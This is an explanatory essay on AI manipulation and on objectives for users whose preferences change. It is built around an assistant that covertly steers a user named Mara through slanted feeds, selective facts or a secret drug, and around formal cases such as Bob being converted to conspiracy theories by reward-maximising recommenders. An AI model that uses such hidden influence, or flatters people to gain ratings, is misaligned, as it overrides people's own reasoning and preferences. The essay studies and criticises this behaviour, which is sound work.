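You can manipulate someone using only true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues imagine someone who wants to stop you from boarding a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. The assistant that mentions only the coast's drawbacks, all of them true, does something similar.

Selecting facts can't be wrong in itself, because nobody can mention everything. Suppose two assistants send Mara the same ten facts about a coastal town. The first picks the facts that matter most to her decision, while the second picks those most likely to keep her inland. She can't tell the assistants apart by reading the messages. But if the town then built a sea wall that stopped the floods, the first would tell her and the second would not.

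Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which seems to capture how it differs from persuasion. This description also suggests a test in which developers change the facts in a simulated conversation and see whether the assistant's advice changes with them.

A lawyer also picks facts for their effect, but the other side in court has a lawyer too. Mara has only one assistant. If it argues for staying, she has to look elsewhere for the opposing arguments, and she may not think to do so unless it tells her.

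A related problem arises when a speaker doesn't care whether an argument is sound. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can serve them as well as a good one. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether the method of influence reveals reasons to the other person.

This resembles an assistant trained only on ratings, since the soundness of its arguments matters to its training only if it affects the rating. On Klenk's account, even the flood warning could be manipulative if the assistant gave it only because such warnings score well. That seems too harsh, since Mara can check the flood records and the warning is good advice whoever gives it. But a speaker's indifference to the truth matters most when the listener can't check the claim, and Mara may have to take the assistant's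 word if it says that people who move to the coast often regret it.

Music or a friend can make a town feel like home without any argument. If every influence of this kind were wrong, the choir would be as bad as the drug. Sarah Buss argues that romantic love often involves, and may even require, behaviour that we could call manipulation.

One way to distinguish them is to ask whether Mara's feelings respond to something the town really has. She warms to it because she enjoys singing with her neighbours, which is part of living there. Through the choir, she discovers something good about the town, even if nobody presents it as a reason to stay. Advertisements that associated the vigorous Marlboro man with cigarettes also worked through feelings, but the cigarettes had nothing to do with his vigour. An assistant would do the same if it played Mara's favourite songs whenever pictures of the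 hills appeared on her screen.

Companionship is harder to judge when the assistant is the companion. Suppose it is warm whenever she talks about the hills and slightly flat when she mentions the sea. She might gradually come to prefer talking about the hills, and then the hills themselves, without noticing why. Training on ratings could produce this pattern without anyone planning it. A friend who was equally warm on both subjects might also make her want to stay, by being good company, but she would have no reason to complain.

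### Intention and definitions for AI

Philosophers developed most accounts of manipulation with people in mind, and many refer to what the manipulator is trying to do. Noggle's 1996 account, for example, depends on which mental states the influencer regards as faulty. It is unclear whether an AI system regards anything as faulty in this sense.

Intention is hard to identify even in people. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. With software, the problem is more common. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps whichever increase sales. The website might end up with features we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

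We could respond that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. We could also hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recommends caution in describing AI models as though they had human intentions. It notes that deception involves misleading someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth, and that experiments can't always establish that a model is doing this.

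Carroll, Chan and colleagues separate four features that a definition of AI manipulation might include:

- **Incentive.** Influencing people in some way increases the system's reward during training. But a system may not act on an incentive, and it can also learn manipulation by imitating human writing, without any reward for influencing people.
- **Intent.** We can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that it has a human-like mind.
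- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is unclear how much she has to know, since even the designers may not understand the system fully.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off. This requires a judgement about which changes are bad and a baseline for comparison.

They describe several ways to make intent measurable. Under one definition, by Henry Ashton, a system intends a result if it had other options, foresees that its action will cause the result, and can observe and does benefit from that result. Mara's assistant could have looked for flats instead, and it can see and benefit from her rating. But researchers may have to examine its internal workings to find out whether it foresees the effect of its stories, and the methods for doing this are still imperfect.

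Another approach is to change the consequences and see whether the system's behaviour adapts. If the assistant praised the hills only in simulations where praise made Mara more likely to stay, that would be evidence that it was praising them to keep her there.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues don't choose a single definition. They think covertness is probably necessary, and they warn that leaving out intent would count accidents as manipulation. But they reject counting all intentional influence, which would include tutoring systems. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote a shorter definition from the same research. Under this definition, a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Harm isn't part of this definition, so it can cover a change that makes Mara's life better.

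Later researchers have made some of these ideas easier to test. Akbulut and colleagues think the process of manipulation is always harmful, but that its outcomes may or may not be. They measure the process by counting manipulative cues in a model's messages, and the outcomes by changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. *CogManip* (2026) sorts 15 strategies of AI manipulation into three groups, which are distorting information, exploiting emotions and using hidden tactics. One hidden tactic is appearing to concede a point so that the user becomes less guarded.

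Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, instead define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. If Mara's assistant secretly aimed to keep her inland, it could meet this definition using only calm, true statements, which a count of manipulative cues might miss. Smith and colleagues also found that exposing a model's tactics and hidden incentives during a conversation greatly reduced its influence. This is some evidence that the influence depended partly on secrecy, though the warnings may also have made people distrust the advice in general.

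### Where written rules put the line

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The wording of Article 5(1)(a), in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, has four main conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
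3. They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and that authorities must assess each case individually. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, says in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that an amendment adopted in July 2026 added two further prohibitions to the article. The ban on manipulation remains in force.

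In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects individual autonomy, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This avoids some of the difficulty of proving what a system or its designers meant to do. The Commission also expects chatbot providers to build in safeguards against manipulation likely to cause significant harm, according to its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*.

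The slanted feed probably meets the first three conditions. It deceives Mara about the coast, impairs her ability to make an informed decision and leads her to stay. But significant harm would be hard to show, because she ends up in a pleasant town that she likes. Article 5 may therefore allow a successful Plan B, though according to the guidelines, practices it doesn't ban can still break other laws, such as those on consumer or data protection.

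Franklin, Tomei and Gorman criticised an earlier draft of the law for protecting behaviour but not preferences. They argue that the two influence each other, and that a system could distort someone's preferences now and affect her behaviour much later. For example, an assistant might spend this year making Mara dislike the coast, and she might turn down a job there five years later. They propose explicitly banning systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. The current wording still refers to behaviour. Adding preferences would make it easier to object to what the assistant did this year, but Mara would probably still have no case if the law kept the requirement of significant harm.

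The June 2023 draft that they discuss also exempted subliminal techniques in systems for approved therapeutic purposes, if the people exposed to them had given specific informed consent. The current paragraph has no such exemption. The requested help wouldn't need one, since Mara knows what the choir is for.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. They may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and they should not exploit psychological weaknesses. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

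Unlike Article 5, these rules don't depend on showing significant harm, so they are closer to the idea that the method itself matters. They would forbid the slanted feed however happy Mara became. But a rule is not evidence of how a model behaves, so developers still have to train models to follow it and test whether they do.

### Judging the five versions by method

The accounts give different verdicts on the five versions of Plan B:

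| Version | Does it bypass or mislead her reasoning? | Is the influence hidden? | Is there pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret drug | It bypasses it | Yes | No |
| Slanted feed | It misleads it | Yes | No |
| Chosen facts | It may, if she expects balanced advice | Only if she doesn't know it is one-sided | Not unless the assistant keeps pressing |
| Requested help | No | No | No |
| Bathing lake | No | The lake isn't, but its purpose is | No |

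The method test rules out the drug and the feed and allows the requested help, which matches most people's judgments. It also explains why forging a reference to get Mara a flat is wrong, because doing so deceives the landlord.

The chosen facts pass the test if the assistant openly argues for staying and answers her questions honestly, but not if it presents those facts as a balanced summary.

The lake is the hardest to classify. Philosophers often distinguish manipulating a person's psychology from manipulating her situation. Joel Rudinow describes a man who pretends to be suicidal to trick a police officer into taking him to a psychiatric hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him, so he has manipulated her situation rather than her psychology.

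Mara's assistant doesn't trick her or force her to do anything. But its hidden purpose still gives her a reason to distrust it, since it was supposed to be helping her move. A council that openly built a lake to encourage people to stay would give her no such reason, even if she changed her mind in the same way.

A more capable assistant could pass the method test and still change what Mara wants. Suppose there are good arguments for both the coast and the hills, and the assistant could persuade her of either by telling her the truth. It openly argues for the hills, answers every question honestly and tells her where to find the opposing arguments. She changes her mind for good reasons. But the assistant chose to argue for the hills because a wish to live there is easier to satisfy, and next year it may do the same with her wish for a garden, a better job or more time with her friends.

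## AI objectives when a person's preferences can change

An assistant that openly argues for the hills, because a wish to live there is easier to satisfy, can obey every rule about methods of persuasion. If it still does something wrong, the fault lies in the objective its developers trained it to maximise. They could try to write one that gives the assistant no reason to favour whichever version of Mara is easiest to please. But most training methods can't represent the problem, because they assume a single reward function that stays the same.

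Carroll and colleagues extended the standard mathematics to people whose preferences change, and used it to compare eight objectives. They found that each either rewards influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that it often permits no action.

### Adding the person to the model

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function scores each step, and the system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

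A dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds the person. It has five parts:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in, such as where Mara lives.
- Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
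- *T* is the transition rule. Given the current state, the current θ and the action, it gives the probability of each next state and each next θ.
- *R*θ is a reward function, with a separate one for each θ.

Suppose the assistant sends Mara a story about storm damage. Her address stays the same, but with some probability her θ changes from coast-loving to hill-loving. Each θ has its own reward function, so the coast-loving function might score this step −5 while the hill-loving one scores it +5. An ordinary Markov decision process has one score per step, but here each step has one for each θ, and the five parts don't determine which to use.

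Carroll and colleagues argue that designers can't avoid choosing which θ to use by treating θ as one more fact about the world and writing a single reward function that depends on it. If the designers score each step by the θ that Mara has at the time, they have already chosen one of several options. Otherwise, they still have to decide which θ to use.

Sometimes designers don't need to decide whose scores count, because one policy is best according to every preference state θ the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. Designers then have to choose an objective that turns the different scores into one number. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once designers have chosen it, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process. The same mathematics can therefore implement a very wide range of answers about whose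 scores count.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to his natural one. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

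Natural Bob and Influenced Bob each have views about Bob's whole life, including the times when he is in the other state. Natural Bob doesn't want to see the theories even if he comes to believe them, while Influenced Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them.

One natural objective is real-time reward, which scores each step by the state Bob is in at that moment. Natural Bob scores the first exposure, so it costs 100. He is then in the influenced state, so every later exposure earns 100. Over *n* steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 100(*n* − 1), or 100*n* − 200, while doing nothing earns 10*n*:

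| Horizon | Constant exposure | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |

For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that best meets this objective is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning have a very similar objective, because a click records what the user wants when they click.

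Adding the scores together assumes that 100 from influenced Bob means as much as 100 from natural Bob. Defending the result on the grounds that Bob ends up happy most of the time relies on the same assumption. If natural Bob could protect himself by changing his score for exposure to −10,000, influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

Another of their examples shows how much this assumption matters. In her original state, a person gives a score of 5 to the system doing nothing and 0 to being influenced. In her second state, she gives 25 to doing nothing and 20 to being influenced, so she prefers the system to do nothing in both states. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because she scores both options higher in the second state. Maximising real-time reward therefore overrides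 a preference she holds in both states.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result that doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the conspiracy example. It covers cases with two cognitive states and no randomness, in which a particular action moves the person from one state to the other and nothing can move her back. Suppose some policy would earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the person, because changing her loses only a limited amount of reward, while the gain continues for as long as the system runs.

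The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but it would cover a permanent version of Plan B. Suppose Mara rates her assistant every month. Plan A averages 5.2 a month from the start. Plan B irritates her for a year, earning 1 a month, and then averages 9.2, so its total overtakes Plan A's in the 25th month. An assistant that maximised her ratings over one year would choose Plan A and look for a flat, while one that maximised them over three years would choose Plan B and try to change Mara's preferences.

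A shorter horizon removes some incentives to change people. It also makes some influence impossible to learn, because a system can't discover a ten-step campaign if its training covers only five steps. But a short horizon can exclude the later drawbacks of influence as well as the benefits. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the next recommendation less. A system with a horizon of one step ignores the lost trust, so it shows clickbait to every reader who still trusts it. A system with a longer horizon shows ordinary news until the final step, then switches to clickbait because there are no later recommendations for the lost trust to affect.

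According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could make it worthwhile for a system to encourage addiction, which takes longer to pay off. Some influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one of their constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing her earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

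It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching during that session. This method evaluates only one recommendation at a time. But Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining the predictor on what happened after its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. They add that real systems are messier, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in practice.

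### Eight objectives

If no horizon is safe, designers could change whose scores they add up. In the table below, *r*ₜ(θ) is the score that a person in state θ gives to step *t*, and Σ is the sum over all steps. The person starts in θ₀, is in θₜ at step *t* and finishes in θₙ. P₀ is a probability calculated assuming the system does nothing. Under every objective except the last, the system should maximise the expected value of the formula.

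| Objective | Formula | Why it is attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It converts Bob once the horizon exceeds two steps |
| Final reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₙ) | People often judge better in hindsight | It converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ₀) | Changing the person's later preferences earns no credit | It can hold people to old preferences, or change them while serving those preferences |
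| Natural shifts reward | Σ Σθ P₀(θₜ = θ) *r*ₜ(θ) | People change anyway, so it uses the preferences they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still change them for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the probabilities of all changes in θ as they were | It rules out influence, then serves the person moment by moment | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
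| Myopic reward | *r*ₜ(θₜ), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to reshape anyone | It chooses clickbait, and it is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θᵖ), where θᵖ is a chosen state | Some states, such as being calm and informed, seem more reliable | Somebody has to choose θᵖ, and serving it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Choose an efficient policy from those that no θ considers worse than inaction | It acts only when all versions of the person accept the result | It often permits only inaction |

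The rating in the coast case is a final reward, since Mara gives it after the assistant has finished with her. Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward because her earlier objections don't count. If the system has a single step with Bob, it earns 100 from influenced Bob for exposing him and 10 from natural Bob for doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare finished answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind they prefer. Because people choose after reading, an answer can affect them before they judge it, for instance by flattering them or hiding a weakness. The resemblance is loose, and if a whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*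 (2026) takes this second view, arguing that training favours what people approve of immediately because they give feedback during the interaction. They may think differently after following the advice and seeing what happens.

### Lock-in

Initial reward removes the incentive for Plan B, but it may give the assistant a reason to stop Mara from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences. The best policy under initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, the system converts him back because it still scores outcomes by his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again later might not help, because if the system has kept him in the influenced state, he will say he wants to stay there.

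Their version of the cooking video game *Overcooked* shows how two objectives can lead a robot to interfere with the same person in opposite ways. The robot helps a human player who cares about the team's score and also enjoys some jobs more than others. The more she does a job, the more she enjoys it. At first she likes delivering plates and has no interest in handling onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked onions. A robot that maximises real-time reward may block the plates until she takes up onion work and comes to like it. A robot that maximises initial reward may instead block the onions, even when adding one would improve the score, because she might come to like handling them.

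An AI can also lock in a person's preferences without obstructing change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences its user, Charlie, had when he started using it. If he approved of his unhealthy thought patterns then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, though he would otherwise have come to question them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the general danger as an AI acting on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing their ability to revise it.

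A system may also keep acting on an old preference because it hasn't detected the change. When *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of generated conversation, all of them chose a user's outdated preference more often than chance errors would predict. The user never stated the new preference, so the models had to infer it from the kind of life event that might come up in passing. If Mara mentions that her sister has moved to the next village, a good human assistant might ask whether she still wants the coast.

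But an assistant shouldn't treat every new answer as a new preference. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses this difficulty. If people's moral judgements shift over time, a model trained on their old answers may fail to predict their later ones, but some of the variation may be inconsistency rather than a change of mind. An assistant that updates too slowly will keep acting on a wish Mara has outgrown, while one that updates too quickly could stop looking for a flat because she had one bad day at the beach.

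Lock-in can affect a whole population too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back to people and then learn from the results. The paper formally models how a group could converge on false beliefs this way. The loop can occur even if no system in it has an objective that favours old beliefs.

### Serving the old preference can change the person

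Maximizing initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences, as it does with Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life. The best policy by his initial preferences is to keep encouraging him to remain a poet, even though his new self gives this −10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues point out that this policy would still be the best no matter how miserable he was.

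In Derek's case, the change is a side effect of getting what he wanted, but in another of their examples, it is how the person gets what he wanted. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can't make him drink two units while he is aiming for two, but it can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This satisfies his original preference, but he now falls short of his new one and worries about it. He scores this situation −5, whereas he scored his original situation −1.

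This matters for the idea that an assistant should satisfy Mara's original desire by changing the world. Her preferences can change even if the one the assistant serves stays fixed, so Plan A could turn out like Derek's career. Suppose she moves to the coast and, after a winter of gales, wants to go back to the hills. An assistant that still served her original preference would have a reason to keep inland listings from her. It would then be treating her the way Plan B did when she lived inland.

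### Influence that every version of the person accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that avoids choosing between versions of a person. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version considers it at least as good as having the system do nothing:

EUθ(policy) ≥ EUθ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

EUθ is the expected total reward when the reward function for θ scores every step. The condition generalises Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which is whether people would judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD then picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

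ParetoUD permits some influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck deciding whether to become a cook or a teacher, and a system could encourage either career. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD permits the system to encourage either one.

Agreement of this kind is rare. Natural Bob gives −100 to every exposure and 10 to every step without one, so he scores any policy with even a small chance of exposing him below inaction, and only inaction passes. *Constructive Alignment* argues that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD is conservative, and suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions, developers should think about whether to build it at all.

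The condition does worse than that in the coast case. Suppose that Mara's scores depend only on where she lives, and that each version of her scores all three policies:

| | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast-loving Mara | 2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Hill-loving Mara | 10 | 6.8 | 10 |

Plan A fails because moving to the coast would be bad for hill-loving Mara, while Plan B passes because it doesn't move her. The assistant may therefore change Mara's preferences but may not look for a flat. Plan A is ruled out even if Mara would never come to love the hills without the assistant's influence. It would be allowed if the assistant had no way to make her love them.

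Designers could fix the result for Plan B by letting coast-loving Mara judge both the assistant's actions and where she lives. If she objects to its campaign, Plan B fails too. But Plan A still fails, so the only policy left is to do nothing. To let the assistant help her move, somebody has to decide that hill-loving Mara's objection doesn't count, and unambiguous desirability was meant to avoid such decisions.

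### The same numbers with a different story

The result most relevant to whether there is a principled line concerns Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. A nudge energises her, and without one she is tired. When tired, Diana rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will hate it.

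Diana's case has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's, and only the story differs. Many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone but that the trainer may nudge Diana. If they are right, no general objective that depends only on this structure can give the correct answer in both cases. Real-time reward influences both of them over a long enough horizon, and ParetoUD influences neither.

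One could resist the example by denying that the cases differ. Carroll and colleagues are unsure about Diana, since ignoring what she says when she is tired may be paternalistic, and they assume only for the sake of argument that nudging her is right. But the argument works for any pair of cases that share a structure and deserve different verdicts, and such pairs don't seem hard to find. For example, a religious conversion and a recovery from a cult could easily have the same four numbers.

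A better reply is that the numbers leave out relevant facts. For instance, the conspiracy theories are false, while Diana is right that exercise will make her feel better. She may also have asked for the trainer and be able to switch it off. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. They note that their model has no explicit way to represent meta-preferences, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one θ to another. The model could then represent Bob's objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist as well as his objection to seeing the theories.

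Their result therefore shows that knowing people's preferences before and after an influence can be too little to tell whether the influence was acceptable. It doesn't show that acceptable and unacceptable influence can't be distinguished. If the difference between Bob and Diana is that one of them was misled, designers can add a variable for that. But they would have to judge what counts as deception before writing the formula, and any mistake in that judgement would carry over into the objective.

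### A budget for influence

Since a system that talks to people can hardly avoid influencing them, designers could limit how much it does so. *Constructive Alignment* proposes an influence budget. The designers first choose a baseline policy for comparison. At each time *t*, they measure the distance Δ(*t*) between the preferences they expect the person to have under the system's policy and those they expect under the baseline. A policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

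- The sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period is no more than a budget *B*.
- Δ(*t*) never exceeds a cap, δmax.

Suppose a scale runs from 0, where Mara cares only about the coast, to 100, where she cares only about the hills. Without the assistant she would stay at 20, her baseline. If the assistant moves her to 30 and she stays there for two years, her monthly distances from the baseline add up to 240. This policy stays within a cap of 15 on the distance but exceeds a budget of 200 on the total. A passing enthusiasm for the hills would add much less to the total, so the budget mainly restrains lasting changes. The formula for the cap limits her distance from the baseline at any moment, so she could move the full 15 points overnight, even though *Constructive Alignment* describes the cap as a limit on speed.

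Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss large changes that cancel out. Suppose Mara would have stayed at 50, but the assistant tosses a coin and makes her adore either the coast or the hills. Her expected position is still 50, so the measured influence is zero. A designer could fix this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average.

A harder problem is that the budget measures the size of a change and ignores its quality. The truthful flood warning could move Mara as far as the slanted feed does. *Constructive Alignment* therefore adds four other constraints:

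- Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not conflict too much.
- She should not regret the whole course of events when she looks back on it at the end.
- Factual errors that affect her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The constraint on factual errors allows the flood warning but excludes the slanted feed. The secret drug is harder to exclude. It needn't give Mara any false beliefs or inner conflicts, and she won't regret the result if it works well. If the assistant is also confident about what she wants, only the budget limits the drug's use, so a weak enough dose would be acceptable.

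*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) describes how users can limit the drift in their own opinions. In its model, the opinions of someone who always clicks drift away from where they started, while those of someone who gradually uses the system less drift back. A user can also adjust her clicking to keep the drift below a limit she has chosen and still see a moderate amount of content. This would suit people who know how far their opinions have moved, but the slanted feed works on Mara because she doesn't know.

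### Choosing a baseline

An influence budget and several of the eight objectives need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's reward functions would evolve under the system's policy and how they would evolve if the system did nothing. For some systems, it isn't clear what doing nothing would be. A news feed, for example, has to show something. Researchers who study social media have compared feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, other recommendation systems and no platform at all. The same feed could count as highly influential or nearly neutral, depending on the comparison.

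Mara's assistant could likewise give her no help, answer only when she asks, or act as a competent human letting agent would. If a letting agent would have told her about the floods, then against that baseline a warning from the assistant is not a departure, and keeping quiet is a form of influence. *Constructive Alignment* lets the baseline vary with the setting, so a tutoring system might be compared with a human tutor.

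Even when designers can identify what would have happened without the system, that baseline may not deserve any authority. Suppose that Mara would otherwise have used a property website that inland developers pay to disparage the coast. Optimizing natural shifts reward would then serve preferences that the developers had manipulated, and giving her accurate information would count against the assistant's influence budget. *Constructive Alignment* makes a similar point about addiction and discrimination, where not intervening may do more harm than intervening.

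Measuring the baseline is a separate problem, because asking people what they want can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* treats every such question as an intervention in its own right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each option. The paper separates three reasons why answers vary:

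- People may be weighing considerations that really do matter differently in different contexts.
- They may have no underlying preference at all.
- They may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as the wording of an option or the order in which it appears.

A system that learns a person's preferences from her answers can easily mistake a preference that its question created for one she already had. If Mara has never thought about lakes, asking her "Would you mind living by a lake instead?" may create the preference she expresses in her reply. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about how the person would currently evaluate each step. On that definition, Mara's preference about lakes may depend on who asks and how.

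Developers can also use this effect deliberately. To learn from people's choices, they need a mathematical model of how people choose, and the model may be wrong. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) includes an experiment that changes only the wording of the question, to bring people's choices closer to the model. The aim is more accurate data, and the method may be harmless when people are comparing clips of a simple task. But it shows that a method of measuring preferences can also have a direction of fit, since developers can respond to a mismatch by changing either the model or how people answer.

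### Objectives that don't depend on what people want

If preferences are this hard to measure and this easy to change, it may be better to leave them out of the objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI system should increase people's power, meaning their ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. The proposal deliberately avoids learning anyone's goals, on the grounds that goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the approach for groups, combining power fairly across people and over time. Its measure can account for what people know about the AI's actions and for the limits of their reasoning.

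Under such an objective, Mara's assistant gains nothing by making her love the hills, because that doesn't increase the number of things she can bring about. Hiding coastal listings would normally count against the assistant, since she can't choose a flat she doesn't know about. The objective would also avoid locking her into one preference, because it rewards keeping both the coast and the hills available, whichever she wants now.

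Maximising her power may serve her actual wish badly. She wants to live by the sea, but an expensive flat there might leave her with less money and fewer choices than she had inland. A friend would probably help her get the flat anyway, while an assistant that maximised her power might advise her to keep saving indefinitely. The objective also doesn't directly protect what she wants. If the secret drug changed her tastes but left her abilities and options alone, her power by this measure could stay the same, so the assistant would have no reason to give her the drug or to refuse if someone else asked it to.

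## What experiments show about AI changing what people think and want

All these objectives guard against an assistant that can change what people want. Plan B's 90% success rate in the coast case is only an illustration, and a real assistant might find Mara much harder to change. To judge how realistic the worry is, we need to know whether AI systems can change people, whether training rewards them for it, and whether it happens in ordinary use. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a chatbot might argue very well when a researcher tells it to but never try to persuade anyone without being told to.

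Most studies measure people's beliefs, such as whether the coast floods, or their opinions on public questions, such as whether the government should pay for sea walls. Mara could change her mind about both and still want to live by the sea.

### Debaters, canvassers and AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that argued for the statement, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

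The human experts had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how much each human group changed opinions compared with the control group, and how much more the AI systems changed them.

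| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

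The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

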